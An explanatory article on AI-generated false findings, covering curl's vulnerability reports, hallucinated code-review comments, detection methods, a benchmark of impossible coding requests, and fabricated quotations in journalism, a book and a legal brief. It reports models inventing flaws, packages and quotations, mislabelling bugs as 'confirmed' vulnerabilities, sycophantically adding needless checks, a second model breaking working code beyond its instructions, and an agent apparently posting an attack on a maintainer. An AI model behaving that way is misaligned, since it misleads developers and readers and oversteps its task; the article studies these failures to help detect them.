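| January 2024 | 64 of 415 reports since the bounty began (15%) | 77 more were ordinary bugs or similar | *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* |
| July 2025 | About 5% of the year's reports | About 20% AI slop; two reports a week | *Death by a thousand slops* |
| February 2026 | One in 20 or 30 | Previously about one in six | Brockmeier |
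| April 2026 | 15–16% | About twice as many reports as in 2025 | *High-Quality Chaos* |

Obvious AI slop cannot explain the whole decline in the confirmed share. If the team had removed the 20% of reports it identified as slop in early 2025, the confirmed share of the rest would have been just over 6%, still far below 15%. Stenberg also noticed more "human slop", though he suspected AI was behind much of it, and the number of bad reports written by a model is unknown. In his February 2026 slides, he put slop at between 30% and 70% of submissions and warned that the exact rate was hard to assess.

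Even after the recovery, a confirmed share of 15–16% means that about five in six reports didn't describe a vulnerability. The bigger change was in the share that turned out to be "just a bug", which rose from 19% in the January 2024 count to about 43% of reports from earlier in 2026, according to Stenberg's November 2026 post *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Combining that with the April figure suggests that only roughly 40% of reports were neither a vulnerability nor a bug, down from 66%, though the periods don't match exactly. Some of that 40% were probably duplicates, which became common once many people were running similar tools on the same code.

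In an email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg counted seven new reports for the week, one of which was a real vulnerability. He considered their quality high, but the other six tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

In his 22 October post *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent. The decline at curl was not universal, since the fake SQLite entries appeared in July of the same year.

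Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. In late May, *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. A report of a real flaw also takes more work than a false one, because someone has to write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. From 26 October they asked people to report minor flaws in public, partly hoping that others would help.

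### Why the fabrications stopped

When Stenberg complained about the HTTP/3 report in May 2025, he wrote that curl had not yet received any valid security report made with AI help. It received one that August, about the flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. His post *A new breed of analyzers* credits the find to Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, and curl merged about 50 fixes from it. Few of these problems were complete false positives, although the team considered many too minor to fix or disagreed with them. Another company, Aisle, reported a confirmed vulnerability the same month.

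The accurate reports arrived while curl was still receiving a lot of AI slop and still paying for reports. Accurate findings therefore didn't require the models of 2026 or an end to rewards. The good reports came from people who had built or chosen tools for reading source code and could judge the results. Stenberg didn't know how much of the Big Sleep work humans had done.

Several things then changed within a few weeks, and they make the improvement of spring 2026 hard to explain.

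TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* recounts that curl received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, none of which identified a vulnerability. The project had already tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 1 February because it had concluded that the reward encouraged people to make up problems.

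Ending the bounty didn't seem to help much at first. curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and in an email of 12 February, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were coming in but that slop had already reached the new inbox. In *curl security moves again* (2026), written on 25 February, he could not tell how much of the drop was due to the move, and he worried that going back to HackerOne would bring the slop back.

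curl did go back on 1 March, without the reward, and the slop did not return. This makes it unlikely that the change of platform alone had kept it away. It leaves open whether the missing money did, or whether reporters were now using better tools. Ending the reward might explain why people stopped sending junk, but it is a poor explanation for the doubling in reports or for their quality.

Other projects provide some evidence against money as the main cause. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others saw the same rise in good reports, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed it. These projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying bounties at around the same time. The poll was informal and people chose whether to answer, so it is weak evidence of how widespread the change was. An attendee at Stenberg's February talk also described a 600%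 increase in slop reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

Newer models may make fewer mistakes about code. They also increasingly work as agents, which can search a repository, open files and run programs. An agent that searches for `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` finds nothing and can drop the idea before a human sees it. In the login example, this would mean that the model could read the file and test its guesses.

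Stenberg observes that AI-assisted reports now often include a good proof of concept, a program that triggers the reported flaw. Writing one used to be difficult, but he says it now takes "a prompt or two". If reporters run these programs before submitting, fabricated flaws are much less likely to get through. The HTTP/3 report also included a proof of concept, which shows why running the program matters.

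These explanations overlap. A better model is also better at using tools, and an agent that can run code makes it easier to produce a working proof of concept. The explanations can't be separated using curl's records, because reporters rarely name the model they used, and Stenberg's published counts don't divide the reports by whether an agent ran the code. The reporters may have changed too, with experienced researchers taking up AI while people mainly after money left. My best guess is that access to the code and the ability to run it mattered most, because tools with that access were already producing good findings in 2025, but I am inferring this from a few examples.

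### How much a working proof of concept tells a maintainer

We can use Bayes' theorem to compare a confident tone with a working test as evidence. The example below uses starting rates similar to curl's, but its figures for proofs of concept are invented.

Suppose that one report in 25 is real. If real and false reports are equally confident and detailed, those qualities don't change the 4% chance that a given report is real.

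Now suppose that a proof of concept works for 90% of real reports and 1% of false ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 40 are real, and 36 of those come with a working proof. Of the 960 false ones, 9.6 do. The chance that a report with a working proof is real is

P(real | proof works) = 36 / (36 + 9.6) ≈ 79%

If one report in six is real, the same evidence raises the chance that a given report is real to about 95%. If the proof fails, the chance drops to about 0.4% in the first case and 2% in the second.

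The result depends heavily on the 1% rate at which proofs work for false reports. If that rate is 10%, the 79% falls to 27% and the 95% to 64%. A proof also counts as working only if a maintainer ran the program and saw the flaw, since anyone can paste in plausible crash output.

A report's tone was probably once a weak clue to whether it was real. Stenberg used to treat excessive politeness, perfect English and many bullet points as signs of slop, so in 2025 a polished report may have been slightly less likely to be real. Once every report involved AI, good and bad ones had the same style, and style became much less useful for telling them apart.

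A serious flaw from September 2026 shows how useful a good proof of concept is. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 code, the kind of error that the fake SQLite advisories described. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that a malicious server could use it to run code on the victim's machine under very specific conditions. The report included a complete, reproducible environment for triggering the flaw, and the team confirmed it within hours. It became CVE-2026-92392, one of very few curl flaws rated high severity in recent years.

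### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

A working demonstration can show that a program behaves as a report describes without showing that the behaviour is a vulnerability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave access only to selected organisations. Someone with access scanned curl's code, and the maintainers received the results on 6 May. Stenberg published the maintainers' conclusions on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

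The scan listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, Stenberg and the security team confirmed one, which they rated low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already described.

In each of these, the model had found real behaviour and misjudged what it meant, whereas the HTTP/3 report cited an invented function. According to the scan's notes, helper agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate against the source code. Such a check should catch a function that doesn't exist, but it is less suited to deciding whether a documented limitation is a vulnerability, because that depends on what curl guarantees to the programmers who use it.

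The word "confirmed" therefore seems to have meant both that the code behaved in a certain way and that this behavior made it vulnerable, but the check mainly supported the first claim. All five findings had this label, though only one became a CVE.

Human experts also find it difficult to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in an email of 18 April that he had confirmed a vulnerability that Friday, then changed his mind and called it just a bug. The Mythos scan did better at the simpler task of finding bugs. It described about twenty that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Several other AI tools had already checked the same code, which left fewer flaws for it to find.

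Five findings are too few to estimate how often the label is wrong, but a larger batch followed in November. OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source projects, emailed curl to report 45 security vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real problems, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, and some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. The findings came with programs to reproduce them, which helped show what the code did but couldn't show whether it was dangerous.

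The last of the 45 was more worrying because it had the logic backwards, and its recommended fix would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that introduced the reported vulnerability.

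## Invented findings in automated code review

The scans of curl covered a whole project at once. Many software teams also run a model on every proposed change, so an invented flaw can reach a developer without anyone submitting a report.

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues read and comment on before accepting it. An automated reviewer receives the diff, which lists the lines the change removes and adds, with a few unchanged lines around them. Some tools also supply the rest of the file or let the model search the repository. The model has to return comments, which the tool attaches to particular lines.

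### A warning about a query that isn't there

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines comments from a review tool that the software company Atlassian runs on its own code, where it writes more than 40,000 comments a month. In one example, a Java change replaces `userService.getUser(req.getUserId())` with `getUserAsync`, which fetches the same user in the background. The model commented that the change "looks vulnerable to SQL injection" because it used `getUserId()` directly, and recommended prepared statements. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input field and a carelessly written program runs them as part of its own query, but the diff contains no query.

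The model probably gives this warning because similar code and warnings often appear together in its training text. Many tutorials show a value from a web request going straight into a database lookup, then warn about SQL injection and recommend prepared statements. The diff has a value from a web request and a function that looks up a user, so the model is likely to produce the same warning. But the diff doesn't paste the value into the text of a query, which is the step that makes such code dangerous. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in C, where words such as `malloc` and `memcpy`, which allocate and copy memory, can set off a warning about safe code.

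The comment could still be right by luck, because `getUserAsync` may fetch the record with an unsafe query in a file that the model never received. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count the comment as a hallucination regardless, because nothing in the diff supports it. The old line passed on the same user ID, so the change would not have introduced the risk.

In another example, a change called `.length()` on the result of `getHeader`, and the model recommended calling `isPresent()` instead. It assumed that `getHeader` returns an Optional, Java's wrapper for a value that may be missing. An Optional has no `.length()` method, so the diff is enough to show that the comment is wrong. The surrounding method does return an Optional, and the model may have attached that type to the wrong function.

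### Safe code and leading questions

Asking a model to find flaws in code implies that there are some. Researchers measure the effect of this by giving models code known to be safe, often a vulnerable program that someone has since fixed.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight models on 228 pieces of code, including many pairs of vulnerable code and its fixed version. Most of the models did poorly on the fixed versions and would have raised many false alarms. One safe program builds a database query in one function and passes the user's input separately to a library, which makes the input harmless. None of the models followed this from one function to the other. GPT-4 reported an SQL injection and explained how an attacker would carry it out.

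Rewording the question could also reverse GPT-4's answer. On another safe database program, it answered correctly all ten times when the researchers asked only whether the program was vulnerable to SQL injection, but was wrong all ten times when they also told it to act as a security expert. This result comes from a single program, and a different version of the expert prompt did not lower its accuracy.

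Ullah and colleagues then edited the code in ways that should not change the answer, such as renaming variables with words associated with vulnerabilities or adding a risky library function but using it safely. Even the strongest models gave wrong answers in 17% to 26% of cases after these edits. A variable's name should not affect the verdict of a model that has worked out how data moves through the program.

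Those models are from 2023, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025) tested six language models and found that renaming still misled all of them, as did code that only appears to clean the user's input. A model's accuracy on ordinary code was a poor predictor of how well it withstood these edits. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) suggests one reason. Models trained to label code without reasoning about it learned the surface patterns of vulnerable code, and then raised many false alarms on patched versions that looked almost the same. Training with explicit reasoning made the models steadier, but they missed more real flaws.

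Newer models may recognise safe code and change it anyway. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), researchers asked models about a safe C function that a simple scanner had flagged. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrongly objected to its pointer arithmetic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the code safe but still added checks it didn't need, which the paper describes as a form of sycophancy, or trying to satisfy the user. When the researchers retested one of their issues in September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 handled it correctly and made no unnecessary changes.

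On larger projects, a model can also link real lines of code into a path that the program never follows. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false positives by cause. About 15% of those from RepoAudit, which the researchers ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arose because the tool missed a branch or misjudged how data flowed, and so analysed paths that don't exist. Each line on such a path may be real, so a reader who checks the lines one at a time would find nothing wrong.

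Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* reports a milder result from a test closer to everyday use. The company ran a reviewer on 15 changes that already passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues with eight, but six of those were requests for more tests, and Imbue considered the other two real problems or possible edge cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a current reviewer with nothing serious to report may ask for tests instead of inventing a flaw.

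Imbue also had a second model act on the comments. In one of the 15 cases, that model went beyond what the reviewer had asked for and broke working code. In Imbue's wider experiments, telling the second model that it could skip issues it wasn't confident about prevented the worst damage. The same instruction would presumably help when the comment itself is wrong.

### Requests for things that don't exist

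Models also invent details when a request names something that doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible coding requests. Some name a package (a reusable piece of software) that nobody has published, some require an algorithm that a theorem rules out, and others set contradictory conditions. Each request has a short note explaining why it is impossible. Fabrications are easier to separate from ordinary bugs in these cases, because any answer presented as a working solution must be ungrounded.

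The researchers added 91 similar requests that can be fulfilled, to catch models that refuse a lot. They gave all 361 requests to 17 models with downloadable weights and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the 6,137 answers. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 answers.

In one request, a user on a deadline needed to load settings from a file with `dotenv-vault-lite`, supposedly a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The package doesn't exist, but 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a command to install it, options with a comment explaining each, a version for the related language TypeScript, and a security tip against committing `.env` files to version control.

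The tip is good advice, since such files often contain passwords. A reader who knows that may trust the rest of the answer more. The options have a similar effect, because people don't usually document settings for software that doesn't exist.

MiniMax-M3 invented another package, `@secure-io/sanitize`, and attributed it to Microsoft. Dasu and colleagues point out that the vendor's name removes the reader's reason to check the registry. The package was supposed to clean untrusted web content, so any program that used it would have relied on it for security. Normally the installation would fail, but attackers can register names that models tend to invent, and a developer who runs the command then installs the attacker's code.

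Overall, the models gave ungrounded answers to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the remaining cases they gave a grounded answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name.

| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Ungrounded answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, 428 | 23% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80 | 27% | 60% |
| Gemma 4, 31 | 29% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 | 37% | 48% |
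| Granite 4.1, 30 | 40% | 45% |
| gpt-oss, 120 | 46% | 36% |
| gpt-oss, 20 | 46% | 39% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 230 | 51% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 671 | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 | 56% | 29% |
| Devstral-Small-2, 24 | 58% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 | 66% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32 | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 | 69% | 18% |
| DeepCoder, 14 | 74% | 13% |
| CodeGemma, 7 | 84% | 5% |
| CodeLlama, 7 | 90% | 3% |

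The models could have refused more without becoming unhelpful, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 answerable requests.

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. The rate of ungrounded answers to requests involving them fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. For invented npm packages and Rust crates, the rate fell only from 100% to 85%. A likely explanation is that textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, while hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist.

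The models gave ungrounded answers much more often when a request looked ordinary. They accepted 94% of invented npm packages with plausible names, but only 14% of misspelled real package names. They gave ungrounded answers to 64% of requests for an example "for our internal docs" and 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one framing, so part of the gap between those last two rates may come from other differences between the requests.

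About two-thirds of the ungrounded answers contained no caveat, which makes them confident fabrications or close to it. In another 19%, the model mentioned a problem and then wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate, because the judge and the human labels agreed on this finer classification only 67% of the time. Some of the confident answers included purported evidence. When asked to rely on a guarantee that Intel processors don't provide, the larger gpt-oss model supplied a supporting quotation and attributed it to Intel's manual.

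The benchmark includes no closed models, and several of its 17 models are from 2023 or 2024. The user also supplies the false name, so the rates don't show how often a model would invent one unprompted. On the answerable requests, which contained nothing false, 5% of answers were still ungrounded.

### A second model as judge

Atlassian's researchers wanted to catch bad comments before developers saw them. HalluJudge gives a second model the diff and the comment and asks whether the first supports the second. In the formal definition, a comment consists of claims c₁ to cₙ, and

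G(cᵢ) = 1 if something in the diff directly supports cᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

A comment counts as hallucinated if G is 0 for any of its claims. In the SQL example, the claim that the code uses `getUserId()` scores 1 and the claim that a query is at risk scores 0, so the comment counts as hallucinated. This definition covers more than fabrication, since a true remark about something outside the diff can also score 0. In practice, the judge rates the whole comment from 0 (fully aligned) to 4 (completely misaligned) instead of calculating G for each claim.

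The researchers tried four ways of prompting the judge. In the first three, it gave a verdict directly, saw five rated examples first, or followed a fixed series of steps. In the fourth, called tree of thoughts, it argued both that the diff supports the comment and that it doesn't, matched each claim to lines of the diff, checked whether the comment went beyond the change, and then weighed the results.

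For the test, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote 143 comments on 97 pull requests. Human annotators classed 32 of the comments (22%) as hallucinated. Gemini 3 with tree of thoughts did best at detecting these. Of the comments it flagged, 85% were hallucinated (precision), and it flagged 85% of the hallucinated comments (recall). Its F1, which combines the two, was also 0.85, against 0.82 for the direct verdict. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Averaging the four strategies was no better than using the best one.

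These scores seem to be averages over hallucinated and sound comments, because no whole number out of 32 gives a recall of 0.85. It is therefore unclear how many of the 32 the judge caught.

A direct verdict from Gemini 3 cost about $0.009 per comment, and tree of thoughts added $0.005. For 40,000 comments a month, that comes to about $360 for direct verdicts or $560 with tree of thoughts, which is very little compared with the cost of the developers' time.

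The judge's results are less encouraging when compared with developers' reactions. Of 557 comments that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 66% had a thumbs-up. Among those the judge passed, the figure was 67% to 72%, depending on the model and strategy. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call this good alignment, but a developer would have learned almost nothing from the judge's approval about whether a comment was worth reading. The judge may still be assessing support correctly, since a well-supported comment can be trivial.

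### Repeated answers

Other detectors look for signs of uncertainty in how a model generates its text. Some examine the model's activations, which requires access to its internals. With repeated sampling, which needs only the finished answers, the user asks the same question several times and distrusts any detail that changes.

Comparing repeated reviews works well for catching invented details when the model is guessing among many options. If 200 line numbers are equally likely, two independent answers agree only once in 200 times. But if a model produces a false SQL warning in 95% of its reviews of a diff, five independent reviews will all contain it 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the user will probably take the agreement as confirmation.

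Ullah and colleagues saw both inconsistent and consistent errors. One of Google's models found a real overflow on its first attempt but called the same code safe on its fifth, an inconsistency that repeated sampling would have exposed. CodeLlama 34B was wrong about the repaired version of that program in all ten runs with each of five prompts, out of six tested. The researchers had set the randomness low, which makes repeated answers more likely, but users of such tools may well do the same.

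Dasu and colleagues cite research on 576,000 code samples in which models often repeated the package names they had invented. This repetition makes it worthwhile for an attacker to register one of those names.

### Token probabilities and the limits of confidence

Another approach is to look at the probabilities directly. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, use a standard measure called generation uncertainty:

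U(P) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(cₜ | x, c₍<t₎)

Here P is a program of n tokens, x is the request, and p is the probability the model gave each token cₜ, given the tokens before it. U is the average surprise per token, so it is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

A single guessed token may barely change U, the average surprise per token. For example, if a line number in a 100-token review comment had a probability of 0.5%, its surprise would be 5.3 (using natural logarithms). If the other 99 tokens averaged 0.3, U would be 0.35. If the model had the file and gave the line number a probability of 97%, U would be 0.30. Ordinary differences in phrasing could easily produce a gap of that size.

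Looking at individual tokens avoids this problem, but it doesn't help when the model gives the false detail a high probability. Rahman and colleagues studied such a case. They use the term security hallucination for code that passes all of its functional tests but not all of its security tests:

Func(P) = 1 and Sec(P) = 0

A program that stores passwords as plain SHA-256 hashes, without the random data that gives identical passwords different hashes, would count as working but insecure. Its flaw makes stolen passwords easier to crack, but it is neither a fabrication nor a false finding, because the model doesn't have to invent anything to write it. The study is still useful because its security tests show which programs are flawed and whether the model's confidence helped predict that.

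Generation uncertainty was a poor guide to security flaws. Twelve models wrote programs for 899 tasks, and 14,495 of the programs worked but were insecure. For 86% of these, the same model's other attempts at the task were also insecure, although each program had at most two others to compare it with. Generation uncertainty separated insecure programs from secure ones with a score of 0.61, where chance is 0.5. It was worse than chance at finding the flawed statement, ranking it first in 5% of programs, compared with 9% for a random order.

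Rahman and colleagues also prove a limit on what such measures can achieve. For a passage W that follows the text u₀,

I(β(P); W | u₀) ≤ E[Σ H]

The left side is the information that W carries about some property β of the finished program, such as whether it is secure. The right side is the expected total entropy of the model's predictions as it wrote W. If a statement has ten tokens and each prediction had an entropy of 0.01 bits, the statement can carry at most 0.1 bits about the program's security. If half of the programs a model writes for a task are secure, it takes a full bit to tell whether a given program is one of them.

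If a model writes the same statement in almost every attempt, a reader can't use it to tell which attempts turned out well. The bound applies only to differences between one model's attempts from the same starting point. Someone who knows about passwords can still read the unsalted hash and see what is wrong with it, but the probabilities don't supply that knowledge.

The same probably holds for the SQL warning. If a model almost always comments on such a diff this way, a high probability reflects that tendency. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which uncertainty measures did poorly at detecting hallucinated review comments.

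SPLASH itself gets a model to read the finished program. The reader works under two instructions, to review the code for security and to review it for style, and SPLASH calculates how willing it would be to copy each token in each case. The difference, called audit pressure, is

dₜ = log p(cₜ | style review) − log p(cₜ | security review)

A high value means that the security reviewer would have written something else at that point. This can reveal a missing check, because the high value appears where the reviewer would have inserted it.

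SPLASH adds up the positive values within each statement and selects the program whose highest statement total is lowest. When a model's attempts at a task included both secure and insecure programs, SPLASH selected a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 65% for generation uncertainty and 54% for a random choice. It ranked the flawed statement first in 58% of insecure programs.

Asking the same reader whether each program contained a vulnerability, yes or no, worked just as well for choosing. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from rereading the code with security in mind, and the formula mainly helps locate the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers used as a judge on a smaller sample, was better at locating it, ranking the flawed statement first 70% of the time, compared with 54% for SPLASH.

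SPLASH is much weaker at flagging insecure programs than at picking the best of several. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 12% of secure programs, it caught 32% of the insecure ones in that sample. A reader looking for flaws in safe code can still report some that aren't there, but these errors matter less when the task is only to choose among programs.

### Requiring a file and a line

A review tool can require every comment to name a file and line and to quote the code there. The developer then knows where to look and can check any claim about the line's contents in seconds.

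The requirement doesn't guarantee that the citation is real. Ding and colleagues propose a score for how well a report supports its claim. An expert lists the k conditions that must hold for the flaw to exist, such as an attacker being able to reach the code, and the score is the share of conditions for which the report gives concrete evidence:

DCS = (number of conditions with explicit evidence) / k

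Under this definition, a code reference or an execution trace counts as evidence just because it appears in the report, so the invented function and debugger output in the HTTP/3 report to curl could have earned a high score. Ding and colleagues also recommend running separate verification tools. Without them, the score could reward a model for fabricating more detail.

Software can check a review comment before a developer sees it by comparing the file, line number and quoted code with the version under review. The same kind of lookup exposed the fake SQLite advisories. The quoted code is the most useful part to check because an invented line of code is unlikely to match anything in the file, whereas any invented line number from 1 to 300 exists in a 300-line file.

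Models can miscount lines in a diff, so a wrong line number doesn't prove that a finding is invented. It may be better to ask the model only for a quotation of the code and use software to find the line number.

A registry lookup can likewise check whether a package name exists, but it also misses some errors. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, 47% of ungrounded answers tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist, which software can often detect. Another 43% used only real code but made false claims about what it did. An invented name can also match a real package by coincidence. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the real `pywfm` is an unrelated machine-learning tool.

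The SQL injection comment would pass a citation check because `getUserId()` is on the line it flags. A stricter tool could require the model to quote the line that builds the query. The diff has no such line, so the model would have to find one elsewhere in the repository, drop the warning, or invent a quotation, which the tool could reject.

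## Invented quotations in a news article, a book and court filings

Quotations in newspapers, books and legal briefs are seldom checked automatically, as quoted code can be, because editors and judges expect the writer to have copied them from a source. In three cases that came to light in 2026, a technology news site, a book about truth and a US government lawyer attributed words to people or courts that had never used them.

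### The Ars Technica article

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from a GitHub account called MJ Rathbun, which appeared to belong to an AI agent. A post on the account's website then attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and several news outlets covered it, although nobody had established that the agent was acting on its own.

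On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published its own story, with quotations attributed to the blog. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written them and that Ars had not contacted him. In one of the quotations, he supposedly warned that false content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces another, in which he supposedly predicted that communities "built on trust and volunteer effort" will need new tools and norms.

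Ars took the article down later that Friday. Two days later its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, took full responsibility, and Ars had dismissed him by the end of the month, according to Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

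### Two accounts of the cause

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents. He guessed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or a similar model to collect quotations or write the article, and that the model made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. The post was only a day or so old, so the model could not have learned its wording in training. If he was right, the case is much like the login review.

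Edwards gave a different explanation on the social network Bluesky. He said he was ill with a fever and trying out an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from Shambaugh's post. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reproduces his account of the next step, in which the tool refused to process the post because of restrictions on content about harassment, and he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Dupré quotes him as saying that he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words" during that exchange.

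If Edwards is right, ChatGPT did have the post. The block on Shambaugh's blog keeps out automated visitors, but a person can copy the page by hand.

Edwards's account is better evidence than Shambaugh's, because Edwards was describing what he had done and Shambaugh was guessing. But it doesn't explain how a paraphrase ended up in quotation marks. ChatGPT may have added them, which would make the quotations its fabrications. Or it may have written an ordinary summary that Edwards mistook for extracts, and the false claim of exact wording would be his. Fisher blames the tool in the note without saying which of these happened.

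The quotations don't help to decide between the two accounts. Both examples above are general remarks that don't mention matplotlib, the agent's name or anything else that only a reader of the post would know. A model could have written them from a one-line description of the story by predicting what a software maintainer in that position would say. A model that had the whole post could also have written them as a summary of what Shambaugh did say, because a summary leaves out such details. His opinions on the subject are fairly predictable, so the sentences would be similar either way. In his reply to Ars, for example, he worried about "personal information gathering, and blackmail at scale", which is similar to the false quotation in which agents research individuals and publish "personalized narratives" at scale.

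The cause matters for preventing the next case. If the page was missing, a clear notice of that in the model's context might have helped, as it did in tests where researchers removed inputs. If the model had the page, the user needed to ask for exact quotations and check them. Strong recent models usually copy accurately when told to, as Claude Opus 5 did with clinical guidelines. But Edwards says he had only asked ChatGPT why another tool had refused.

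### Twenty-six quotations in a book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later Benjamin Mullin, a New York Times reporter, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Times published its findings on 19 May. In a statement that the Miami Herald published, Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing. By October he had counted 26 faulty quotations in the book, which has more than 400 citations (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*).

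Details of only a few are public, and they differ in kind:

| Person quoted | What was wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She denies ever saying it | Invented, or rewritten beyond recognition |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | She says the book misrepresents her views on emotion | Invented or altered |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | Several words were not his, though he accepts the meaning | Altered |
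| Meredith Broussard, author of *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words come from a radio interview, not from her book | Misattributed |
| Unnamed DARPA researcher | Rosenbaum mentions no source | Unknown |

According to FlowingData, which reproduces the passage from the Times, the book quoted Swisher as writing that a sophisticated language model "is like a mirror" and reflects our own morality back at us. She replied that she "never said that" and complained that it made her sound stiff. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) lists Barrett's quotations among material that chatbots had hallucinated or that appeared to be fabricated, a description too vague to show whether they were based on a real passage.

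Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. This fits McIntyre's case well. A model asked to improve a page will usually return the whole page, and unless the request says otherwise, it may also smooth the sentences inside quotation marks. The explanation could even fit Swisher's case. Rosenbaum says that the new edition quotes her correctly, so there may once have been a real remark in that place. But he doesn't show any earlier version of the quotations, which readers would need to tell an edit from an invention. Broussard's case could have happened without a model, since people also mix up where they read something.

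To clarify OpenAI's position on truth, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT, and his own essay prints the answer as a quotation attributed to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The wording may be exact, but a sentence generated by a company's product is not a statement of the company's position.

### False quotations from real cases

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, and they often quote the sentence they rely on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous case of this kind, lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Garner, who writes on legal language for the ABA Journal, calls it "the easy case" in retrospect, because a search for the name of an invented case finds nothing. A false quotation from a real case is harder to spot, since the name, court and year are correct. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* similarly says that a search in a standard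 citation checker doesn't catch real cases cited for things they don't support.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a lawyer with 17 years at the U.S. Attorney's Office. Renfer testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked, and used AI to catch up. He failed to check the quotations. After the plaintiff found the problems, Renfer at first told the court they were clerical errors from an unfinished draft and did not mention AI.

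The dispute was about the administrative record, the documents an agency had in front of it when it made a decision. Renfer's brief quoted an appeals court as holding that review "is limited to the administrative record that was before the agency". The real opinion describes review as "typically limited to the administrative record that was available to the agency". Replacing "available to" with "before" is harmless, but leaving out "typically" turns a general tendency into a rule. The real passage then explains why courts often look beyond the record in environmental cases.

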